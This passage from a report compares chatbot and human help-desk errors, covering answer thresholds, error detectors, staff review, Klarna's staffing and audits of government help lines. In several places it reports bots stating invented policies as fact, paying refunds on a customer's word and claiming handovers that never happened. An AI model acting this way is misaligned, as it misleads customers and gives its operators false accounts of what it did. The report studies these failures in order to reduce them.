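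*AI Hallucinations in Tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) comes closer to separating the two questions. In its first experiment, with 1,004 participants, hallucinations in a ChatGPT travel itinerary lowered its perceived accuracy. People who thought the itinerary less accurate also found it less useful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Hallucinations had no significant effect on willingness except through this chain. This is consistent with people having to notice an error before it puts them off, though the experiment varied only the errors and not perceived accuracy itself.

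The second experiment, with 241 participants, added the outcome of the trip as a factor. Participants were less willing to follow the advice after a bad outcome than after a good one, and less willing still when a hallucination accompanied the bad outcome. A traveller who finds a museum closed discovers the error, however the advice was worded. However, Rejón-Guardia and colleagues cite work by Christensen and others in which some users adopted itineraries with obvious errors because they saw the AI's advice as neutral or personalised.

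Complaints mix up the two questions as well. The number a company receives is roughly

$$\text{complaints} = \text{false answers} \times P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{complain} \mid \text{notice}).$$

Suppose a bot gives 600 false answers a month, 10% of the customers who receive them notice, and half of those complain. The company then receives 30 complaints. If a new version writes more smoothly and only 5% notice, complaints fall to 15 even though the bot misinforms just as many customers.

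Satisfaction scores have a similar flaw. In an experiment by Spatharioti and others, which Blanchard and colleagues review, people who researched cars with a language model were more satisfied than those who used ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated the model 3.55 out of 5 when they had no search results and about 3.3 when they did. A company that judges its bot by satisfaction alone would have a small incentive not to help customers check the bot's answers.

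### Customers who check

Some customers are much more careful than this. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted false information in a model's replies and watched how people worked. The people least influenced by it tended to read the task carefully at the start, verify the model's reply and then work more independently, while those most influenced kept going back to the reply throughout the task.

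Shoppers also say they check AI recommendations. Retail Times reports a survey by Rithum, an e-commerce software company, in which 28% of shoppers turned first to a search engine. Another 17% went to friends and family, and 17% to their own experience of the product. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest.

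These figures are weaker evidence that shoppers detect errors than they look. A shopper can reject a kettle because it is ugly or too expensive, even if everything the AI said about it was true. Doug Garnett, a commentator in a RetailWire discussion, argues that shoppers look further after a brand recommendation whether it comes from an AI or anyone else. Shoppers can also be swayed without noticing. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. The summaries made people more willing to buy, and the models had changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases.

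Distrust is also only limited help to someone who doesn't know the answer. On the exam questions, participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Customers' ability to catch a wrong answer depends mostly on what they already know. Someone who bought a kettle 40 days ago will object at once if a bot says it arrived 400 days ago, but doesn't know the shop's returns period and so can't tell if the bot gets that wrong. A search might find the returns page, but the customer then has two conflicting answers from the same company and no obvious way to choose between them. Cursor's users could confirm for themselves only that the logouts were happening.

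## When a bot should answer, abstain or hand over

Customers seldom notice a false answer, so the company has to decide before sending a reply whether the bot should give it. The bot can instead abstain, perhaps with a link to the relevant page, or hand the customer over to a member of staff.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer from the bot saves the company $B$ compared with a handover, and a wrong one costs it $C$. A handover then counts as zero. The correctness threshold from exam scoring applies with $L = C/B$, so sending an answer pays on average only if its probability of being right, $q$, satisfies

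$$q > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970.

Suppose a correct answer saves the kettle shop €5 of staff time, while a false refund rule costs it €95 in compensation, complaints and lost business. The bot should then state a refund rule only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. If a wrong answer about whether the kettle comes in green costs €1, the threshold for answering that question is 1/6, or about 17%.

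A single threshold for all questions would be a mistake. If the bot is 80% likely to be right on each question, answering the colour question gains €3.80 on average and answering the refund question loses an average of €15. A 95% threshold for both would make the bot hand over the colour question and give up the €3.80, while a 17% threshold for both would make it answer the refund question and lose the €15.

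The harm from a wrong answer can also depend on what the answer is. Kalai and colleagues mention signs that give a lift's capacity, which are dangerous if they overstate it. At the shop, wrongly promising a refund and wrongly refusing one probably do different amounts of harm, so the two replies could reasonably have different thresholds.

Handovers are not free either, because staff need paying and customers have to wait. $B$ and $C$ already include this, since both are measured against a handover, but it is easy to forget when estimating them. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, put the cost of a needless refusal, $C_R$, into the formula. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer to question $i$ costs $L_i$, so the model should answer when its probability of being right, $p_i$, satisfies

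$$p_i \ge \frac{L_i - C_R}{1 + L_i}.$$

If an error loses 9 points, the confidence threshold for answering is 90% when refusals carry no penalty and 70% when a needless refusal loses 2 points. A help desk with a long queue should therefore let its bot answer somewhat more often.

### Leaving the decision to the model

An operator might skip the arithmetic and tell the bot to weigh the risks. Lei and colleagues tested this on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline, for instance because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Language models estimated how serious an error on each question would be by repeatedly comparing four questions and picking the most and least serious. Their ranking agreed fairly well with one from 25 people (a correlation of 0.71).

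Four models answered the questions under three conditions: with no extra prompt, with a short hint about refusing, and with an instruction to assess each question's risk first. The score runs from 0 to 1 and takes into account how serious each error is.

| Model | No extra prompt | Hint about refusing | Instruction to weigh risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
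| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The hint helped every model, but the instruction to weigh risk barely helped two of them. Lei and colleagues suggest that models struggle to judge from a single question how harmful an error would be. A company knows much more about the harm an error would do to its business, so it would do better to set a threshold for each type of question itself.

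A more capable model may be worse at declining questions it shouldn't answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, while Gemini declined 92%, and its overall score was lower (0.730 vs. 0.823). In a further test, turning on reasoning made all four models more accurate but less likely to decline. The benchmark favours caution more than a help desk would, since half of its questions should be declined, and the ranking of models changes a lot when needless refusals are penalised heavily.

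### Missed errors and false alarms

A threshold is only useful if the company can tell how likely each answer is to be right. In practice, the company only has a detector that misses some wrong answers and flags some right ones.

Suppose the bot drafts answers to 10,000 questions and 400 of the answers (4%) are wrong. A detector that catches 80% of the wrong answers flags 320. If it also flags 10% of the 9,600 right answers, that adds 960 false alarms. The company then holds back 1,280 answers, only a quarter of which are wrong. It still sends 80 wrong answers.

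Whether this result is good depends on the costs. The table compares it with using no detector and with using the same detector on a stricter setting (all figures are invented). Coverage is the share of questions that the bot answers. The error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls selective risk.

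| | No detector | 80% caught, 10% false alarms | 95% caught, 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers held back | 0 | 1,280 | 4,220 |
| Coverage | 100% | 87.2% | 57.8% |
| Wrong answers sent | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Error rate | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Net saving if an error costs €95 | €10,000 | €35,600 | €26,900 |
| Net saving if an error costs €1 | €47,600 | €43,120 | €28,780 |

For refund questions, the detector more than triples the saving even though three-quarters of its alarms are false, because a false alarm costs €5 and a missed error costs €95. The stricter setting lets through the fewest errors, but it holds back so many right answers that the shop saves less. For questions where an error costs €1, the shop does best without a detector.

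*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula that links these quantities. In the shop's terms, with $t$ as the threshold, the average saving per question is

$$(B + C) \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{error rate} - t).$$

The bot therefore saves money only if the share of right answers among those it sends is above the threshold.

Neither coverage nor the error rate means much alone. A company can make its bot look better by withholding answers at random. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that this lowers the hallucination rate without improving any decisions. If the shop held back 1,280 answers at random, it would send about 349 wrong answers instead of 400, but 4% of the answers it sent would still be wrong. A vendor who advertises fewer hallucinations should therefore be able to say how many questions the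 bot still answers.

To make fewer errors while answering the same share of questions, a bot needs a better way to rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two ways of ranking a small Qwen model's answers to science questions. When the answers were ranked by average token probability, the model could answer only about 1% of the questions at a 10% error rate. When the model checked its own answers, it could answer 46%. The gain was much smaller on a set of questions about common misconceptions.

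Self-checking can also have a much higher false alarm rate than the 10% in the example. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work caught more errors than any other reviewer but also rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family. The experiment was small, and the 35% represents only 18 answers, but at that rate the shop would hold back 3,360 correct answers.

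### Limits on what the bot can write and do

For prices, refunds and legal terms, staff can write the exact wording in advance and let the model only choose which reply to send. The model then can't invent a 21-day limit, but it can still choose the wrong reply, and staff have to keep the replies current. Some companies restrict human agents in much the same way. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, follow decision trees with predefined responses.

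A less rigid option is to let the bot answer only by quoting the company's documents. Ordinary software can check each quotation word for word against its source, so the bot can't change 60 days to 30. The nearest evidence comes from LinkedIn's simulations, where similar but looser limits helped make unsupported answers very rare. Quotation doesn't help if the page is out of date or about outside sellers. The answers are also clumsy when a customer needs the bot to combine two rules or count the days since a purchase.

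If a bot can issue refunds, software outside the model should enforce the limits. The refund software can look up the order date and block a refund after 60 days, whatever the customer or the bot has written. A similar lookup would have stopped the bots that paid out on a customer's word in Shi and colleagues' banking test. Programmers have to write every rule, and customers with a fair claim to an exception will need a person's help.

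These checks cover what the bot does but not what it writes. The company can partly fix this by having the software write the confirmation from the payment record. Likewise, "I'm connecting you to a colleague" should go out only after the software has opened a ticket. This would have spared some of Cursor's customers a long wait.

### Rules for handover

The best evidence on handovers comes from a field experiment on Taobao in August 2024, with 647 agents and 680,676 chats. A randomly chosen group of agents supervised a bot that handled standardised problems, about 6% of all chats, while the other agents handled everything themselves. Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 of the bot's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

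| Reason for handover | Share of chats | Duration | Rating out of 5 | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the bot's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The supervising agent stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
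| No handover | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |

Handing over only after the customer got annoyed worked badly. Those handovers came late in the chat, and the agents who took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing, which seems plausible. But the experiment randomized the assignment of agents and not the reasons for handover, so the chats that went wrong may have been harder in ways the comparison didn't account for.

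The experiment also didn't measure whether the replies were true. A customer who believes a false refund rule has no reason to come back, so the return rate could stay the same even if the bot confabulated a fair number of times. The low ratings for chats without a handover may reflect the bot's manner more than its accuracy, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret them.

None of the triggers in the table would reliably catch a confident false answer, because neither the software nor the customer may see anything wrong. A rule based on the subject could. If the shop has no page on gift card refunds, it can send every question about them to staff until someone writes one. This costs staff time on questions that the bot would sometimes have got right. (Proposed rules on reaching a person may take part of this decision out of companies' hands.)

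### Approval by staff

The most cautious option short of removing the bot is to have a person approve every draft. This works only when reviewers notice the errors, and they often don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tendency to over-rely on automated output "automation bias" and says it varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures for companies' greenhouse gas emissions that had supposedly come from an AI. The screen showed each figure next to its source table and the rules for reading it. Participants corrected 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes they had to understand a rule to see. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no meaningful difference, and people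 spent about as long on correct figures as on wrong ones (55 and 54 seconds). Participants who were more sceptical of AI did better.

If staff at the shop caught errors at these rates, they would send out 72 of the 400 wrong drafts if the mistakes were all plain slips, and 276 if spotting them took some understanding of the refund rules. The automatic detector in the earlier example let through 80. An invented number of days is probably close to a plain slip if the returns page is open beside the draft. A reply that applies the wrong seller's rule is probably closer to the kind of mistake that takes understanding to spot.

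Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions in both experiments were single values, not fluent text. Fluent drafts are plausibly even harder to check, given how customers respond to them, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

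Some reviewers are good at catching errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one confabulation in 50 draft hospital notes, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, although omissions were harder to spot. A missing gift card exception in an otherwise correct reply would be such an omission.

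Approval also uses up the staff time that the bot was supposed to save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when checking pays, for an AI reviewer that looks for wrong figures in a draft. Checking every line takes 27 minutes and an error that escapes costs ten hours, so a full check pays only if more than

$$\frac{27}{600} = 4.5\%$$

of drafts contain an error. At the shop bot's 4%, it would narrowly fail to pay. Cheaper checks caught much less. The reviewer found 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

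Health care providers have tried having staff approve AI-drafted replies to patients' messages on a large scale. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that got no response, which gave staff more to read. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that nearly all drafts needed editing and that time savings were inconsistent. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which also concluded that drafts can add editing work.

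Customer service staff may edit suggested replies less. In *A System for Human-AI collaboration for Online Customer Support* (2023), 18 agents sent an average of 16 messages each and edited only two of the suggested replies before sending them. The suggestions were answers to frequently asked questions, so they may have needed fewer changes. One agent said "I just had to copy them", but copying a wrong suggestion would pass the error on to the customer.

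### Correcting customers already misinformed

Some false answers will get through any of these measures. To correct them, the company needs to log each reply, the passages in the bot's input and the customer who received the reply. When someone spots a false rule, staff can search the log for other replies that contain it and write to everyone who received them. This should work best for errors that the bot repeats, which detectors based on repeated sampling tend to miss.

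If the shop reached half of its 80 misinformed customers before they acted, it would avoid about €3,800 of the €7,600 that the errors would cost. But it would have to store more personal data, pay people to audit replies and send some embarrassing emails. There is less evidence for this option than for the others. The Cursor case at least shows the need for it, since several customers received the false rule and a public correction reaches only those who see it.

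### Klarna's return to human agents

The payments company Klarna is well known for changing course on its use of a chatbot, but its own statements give very little support to the popular account that hallucinations forced it to hire back the people the chatbot had replaced.

The story goes back to an interview that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave to Bloomberg in May 2025. The Star carried it as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know they could always reach a human. The article doesn't mention false answers. They may have been part of the lower quality, but Siemiatkowski blamed the focus on cost. CX Dive quoted an outside commentator who pointed to customers' frustration with impersonal service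 and limited access to people.

Klarna also still used a few thousand human agents through outside firms, and heise online's *After AI offensive* stresses that customers never had to rely on AI alone. The new recruitment began with two people working remotely, and Klarna hoped that such workers would eventually replace the outsourced agents. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that "we're very much still AI-first". After Siemiatkowski clarified the remarks, March (2025) also concluded in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that the company was not retreating.

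Later figures fit that reading. In November 2025, CXM (2025) reported Siemiatkowski as saying that Klarna's customer service AI was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved about 60 million dollars. Klarna spent 55 million dollars on customer service and operations in the first quarter of 2026, up from 51 million a year earlier, but this figure doesn't separate spending on people from spending on software (Klarna, 2026). In November 2026 the company announced an AI assistant for tasks such as returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). Klarna had promised customers a way to reach a person while giving more of the work to AI.

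## How the errors of human staff differ

Human staff can also give customers wrong answers. Private companies seldom publish their staff's error rates, but auditors regularly test public help lines by posing as callers and asking questions whose answers they already know.

### How often staff are wrong

In July 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, made 420 calls to 1-800-MEDICARE, the help line of the public health insurance programme for older Americans, asking each of six common questions 70 times. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2004), staff gave an accurate answer in 61% of the calls and an inaccurate one in 29%. The other 10% produced no answer, mostly because of dropped calls or transfers to closed offices. Staff could search prepared written answers, called scripts, while the caller waited.

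The results of more recent audits range from much better to much worse. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes 167 test calls to the agency. The US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) sent auditors unannounced to local offices of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and published the results in *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026). TIGTA also listened to recordings of real calls for *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026).

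The table also includes three older audits. Finkelstein (2004) reported on one, a separate GAO test of the phone lines doctors call with questions about billing Medicare. The other two are *Taxpayer Experience at the Taxpayer Assistance Centers Could Be Improved*, from 2004, and a 2011 announcement by TIGTA.

| Service | Published | Test | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare billing lines for doctors | 2004 | 300 calls | 96%, including incomplete answers |
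| 1-800-MEDICARE | 2004 | 420 calls | 29%, plus 10% with no answer |
| IRS offices | 2004 | 250 questions | 33% |
| IRS phone lines, website and offices | 2011 | Tax law questions | None |
| Canadian tax agency, personal tax | 2025 | Test calls | 83% |
| Canadian tax agency, benefits | 2025 | Test calls | 44% |
| Canadian tax agency, business tax | 2025 | Test calls | 46% |
| IRS offices | 2026 | 61 visits with full assistance | 46% |
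| IRS phone lines | 2026 | 200 recorded calls | 7% |

The range of error rates, from zero to 96%, probably reflects the tests at least as much as the staff. Auditors choose the questions, and some count an incomplete answer as wrong. The GAO's 29% error rate includes 20 calls in which staff said that enrolling in part of Medicare was a personal decision and that they couldn't answer. A researcher testing a bot would have recorded these as abstentions.

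Test callers also have to ask general questions, because they have no real account. Most real callers ask about their own account, and staff find those questions easier to answer correctly. In recordings of real calls about personal tax, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that 93% of answers about a caller's account were accurate, compared with 50% of answers to general questions. The tax agency replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) that its own reviewers found 92% accuracy, that general questions make up about a fifth of its calls, and that the worst result came from only 50 test calls. These are fair points, but if the 50 calls were a random sample, the true accuracy on the questions in those calls would still be between about 9% and 30%.

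The agencies' own accuracy figures may also be too high. In one month, the contractor that ran most of the Medicare line scored its accuracy at about 94%, while a separate study found 39–69% accuracy on questions about the new drug benefit. In Canada, the agency's evaluators rated every call in a sample on business tax as accurate and complete, but auditors who listened to the same calls judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete. A company's own accuracy figure for its bot could be too high as well.

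### Staff and models on similar questions

Nobody seems to have published the fairest comparison, which would put the same questions to a help line's staff and to a language model. The Canadian auditors came close when they put six tax questions to the agency's chatbot, Charlie, which got two right, and to publicly available AI tools, which got five right. They don't say whether staff were asked the same six.

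Charlie's low score is also weak evidence about language models. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as a rule-based bot, so it chooses among prepared replies. The score of five out of six is encouraging but could be luck, since a tool that is right half the time would score at least that well in about 11% of such tests.

Agencies may measure the accuracy of their chatbots even less than that of their staff. In June 2026 TIGTA recommended that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat applications it uses in tax collection (Glover, 2026, *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*).

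### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), sorted errors by what goes wrong between intention and action. In a slip, the plan is right but the action isn't, as when an agent means to type "60 days" and types "6 days". In a lapse, memory fails, as when an agent forgets to mention the exception for gift cards. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. The agent may apply a familiar rule to a case it doesn't fit, or have no rule and work out an answer from a poor understanding of the subject. Reason classed deliberate departures from procedure separately, as violations.

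Many of the wrong answers in these audits look like mistakes. The GAO asked whether someone with a certain income could get a $600 credit towards prescription drugs. Some kinds of income don't count, but the list of them was in a second script. Most staff added up all the income, and 55 of the 70 calls produced a wrong answer. In another call, a representative read that patients need adequate "trunk strength", meaning upper body strength, to get a power wheelchair, and told the caller that the wheelchair had to fit in the trunk of the car.

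The IRS audit also involves violations. Employees must use an interactive tool that asks about the taxpayer's situation and then produces the answer. A January 2025 memo warned that employees could be disciplined for not using it, but in the following months TIGTA's visitors saw employees answering without it. IRS managers said that some had tried to answer questions they weren't trained to handle.

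Reason's categories fit models only loosely. When sampling happens to pick an unlikely wrong token, the error resembles a slip, because the model will probably answer correctly if asked again. A confabulation is closer to the kind of mistake people make when they have no rule to apply. The distinction helps predict whether asking again will work. Human agents' slips and lapses occur irregularly, so another agent will probably give the right answer, but mistakes tend to recur, and agents with the same training and scripts tend to share them.

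Violations of procedure are easier to prevent in a bot than in human staff, because ordinary program code can search the company's documents before every answer. The model may still use the results incorrectly.

### Which questions fail

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that human errors are predictable in a way that AI errors are not. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more mistakes when tired, and often say "I don't know" about subjects they are bad at. Schneier and Sanders say AI errors occur at seemingly random times, are spread fairly evenly across subjects, and are worded as confidently as correct answers. If so, a company could not guess which answers to check.

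The Medicare calls support the claim about people. Two of the six questions, on the $600 credit and on enrolment for people with an employer's insurance, produced 69% of the inaccurate answers. Staff correctly answered the easiest question, which one script clearly covered, in 81% of calls. In TIGTA's visits, 20 of the 28 wrong answers concerned a single question, about recovering one's share of a joint tax refund when a spouse has old tax debts.

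The claim that AI errors don't cluster is harder to defend. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, nearly 4,000 questions from a Japanese quiz app that also records how many human players answer each question correctly.

| Does the answer have a Wikipedia article? | GPT-4o wrong | Players wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.4% | 58.1% |
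| Only a redirect to another article | 7.8% | 58.9% |
| No | 12.7% | 59.5% |

GPT-4o was almost four times as likely to be wrong when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, but the lack of an entry made hardly any difference for the players. (The error rates of the model and the players aren't directly comparable, because players could answer before they had seen the whole question.) The model also failed some questions that most people found easy. When asked for a portable light, used in camping, whose name comes from the Greek for "torch", 67% of players correctly said "lantern", but GPT-4o often said "torch".

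A language model would be weak on questions about a small shop's refund limit, since little or nothing on the web mentions it, though the shop's staff may find them very easy to answer.

Other studies have also found that models' errors cluster. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) looked for simple filters that catch a model's errors in specialised code. One filter, which blocks three nonexistent operations, applied to 35% of a small Qwen model's errors. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested seven systems with questions about the EU's AI Act, and the systems repeatedly failed on certain questions. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' errors in mathematics clustered more tightly than people's, the opposite of what Schneier and Sanders suggest, though the model errors in that comparison were synthetic.

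It is less clear whether models tend to fail on the same questions that people find hard. On the word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), most models did better on the puzzles that people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 47% of the puzzles that all three human attempts got right and 18% of those that all three got wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three got wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that models were not reliably worse at grading the school answers that people struggled to grade consistently. In the AI Act test, failures rose with the difficulty an annotator had assigned, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many points an answer had to cover.

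Two studies of reasoning found a closer match between models' errors and people's. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 open models on everyday situations, such as whether soup on a stove will heat up, and found that their errors closely resembled people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people and models made each type of error in similar proportions. The results may be mixed because models err much as people do when they reason about familiar things, while their errors of recall depend on what was in the training text. Most questions about company rules depend on recall, or on finding the right page.

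Asking the model which questions it finds hard doesn't help much. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to their success. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models' estimates of what students find hard agreed more with each other than with the students' results. A company therefore has to test its bot to find the subjects it is weak on, because neither the bot's own ratings nor the staff's experience predicts them well.

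Unlike human staff, a model doesn't tire over a shift. These audits can't show how much fatigue affects staff errors. The GAO spread its calls over the day and the week but broke down its results by question, not by hour. Schneier and Sanders add that some models seem to be better at finding facts near the beginning and end of a long document than in the middle. A long conversation or a large number of retrieved pages may therefore affect a bot somewhat as a long shift affects staff.

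### Hesitation and asking a colleague

A human agent who isn't sure can put the caller on hold. TIGTA counted 106 holds in its 200 recorded calls, and staff typically use holds for research. In the Canadian test calls, callers were on hold for 27% of their time with an agent, while the agent searched for information or transferred them. Holds are tedious, but the caller at least knows that the agent is looking something up. A bot searches in seconds, and its reply reads the same whether or not it found the right page.

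Staff can also reveal doubt while giving a wrong answer. One Medicare representative wrongly suggested that the programme would pay for a routine eye exam except for the "refraction", and added, "but I don't know exactly what that is", which would have led a careful caller to check. The representative who mentioned the car trunk gave no such warning and, when the caller asked for clarification, explained the false rule in more detail, much as a bot might.

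So hesitation is a useful sign in some calls and absent in others. None of these audits compared how often staff hesitated before right and wrong answers, so there is no human figure to match those for bots.

Asking a colleague helps if the colleague is likely to know the answer. When the GAO's callers asked which drug discount card would be cheapest, three representatives seemed unaware of a web tool that 53 others used successfully. Almost any colleague could have told them about it. Asking would have helped less with the $600 credit, because most colleagues would have made the same mistake.

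### One question from 1,000 customers

Suppose 1,000 customers ask a shop the same question, and each member of staff has a 5% chance of answering wrongly, independently of the others. About 50 customers will be misinformed, usually between 36 and 64. If all 1,000 ask a second time, two or three will get a wrong answer both times.

If the shop has a bot that is always wrong on 5% of questions and always right on the rest, it also misinforms 50 customers in 1,000, averaged over many questions. But when 1,000 customers ask the same question, the bot misinforms all of them or none, and asking again doesn't change whether the answer is right.

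Real staff and real bots fall between these extremes. Let $p$ be the average error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between errors in two answers to the same question. If a customer has had one wrong answer, the chance that the next is also wrong is

$$p + \rho(1-p).$$

The number of misinformed customers among $n$ then has a standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically is from the average, of

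$$\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

The GAO's results allow a rough estimate of $\rho$ for staff, because its callers asked each question 70 times. Of the answers they received, 32% were inaccurate. If every caller who got an inaccurate answer had called again with the same question, about half would have got another inaccurate answer, because so many of the errors were on one question. That gives a $\rho$ of about 0.26.

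| Who answers | Average misinformed per 1,000 | Standard deviation | Chance that a second answer is also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who err independently ($\rho = 0$) | 50 | 7 | 5% |
| Staff with the clustering found on the Medicare line ($\rho = 0.26$) | 50 | 111 | 30% |
| A bot that always repeats itself ($\rho = 1$) | 50 | 218 | 100% |

The middle row is only an illustration, since six questions are very few and staff with a 5% error rate may share fewer of their errors. But it shows that contrasting independent staff with a uniform bot makes the staff look better than they are, because people who read the same bad script make the same error.

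The last row overstates the problem for most bots. Darshan and colleagues found that many errors vary between samples, so many wrong answers would change on a second try. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also notes that a model sampled repeatedly gives a spread of answers to the same multiple-choice question. A customer who is told "30 days" and then "60 days" at least has reason to doubt both answers.

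A customer can also get a second opinion from a bot in seconds, whereas the average Canadian test call lasted 50 minutes, 33 of them spent waiting for an agent. According to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026), 16 to 17 million people account for its 25 to 32 million calls a year. The agency attributes many of the repeat calls to high demand, so frequent calls aren't evidence that people check the answers they get.

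An error that a bot makes every time is easier for the company to find than an occasional human error, but more dangerous to miss. One test question reveals it, whereas if staff answer a question wrongly 5% of the time, the company needs 59 test calls for a 95% chance of hearing at least one wrong answer. Until someone tests the bot, no customer gets a conflicting answer that might reveal the mistake. Customers who compare notes find that they all heard the same false rule, which makes it look like real policy. Cursor's users believed the one-device rule was a company decision partly because nothing contradicted it for the first few hours.

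### Different models, the same errors

A customer could also ask another company's chatbot, but different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

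Tan and colleagues found that a second model shared only 9.6% of the first model's repeated errors, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 60%. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, with three wrong answers to choose from. The 9.6% covers all the questions on which the first model repeated an error, including those that the second got right, and the answers were free text. A second model is therefore still useful, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people would be.

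Putting the same question to several models doesn't eliminate errors, because the models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but it was often outvoted.

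Errors that models share also distort automatic grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked the errors they shared with it as correct. They used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge given the company's returns page should do better.

For help desks, the risk of shared errors is probably greatest with rules that apply to many companies, such as the legal right to return goods bought online. If several shops use similar models and give them no document on the subject, their bots could all tell customers the same false rule. The shops' staff might share a misconception too, but they don't all have the same training.

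### Confabulation in healthy people

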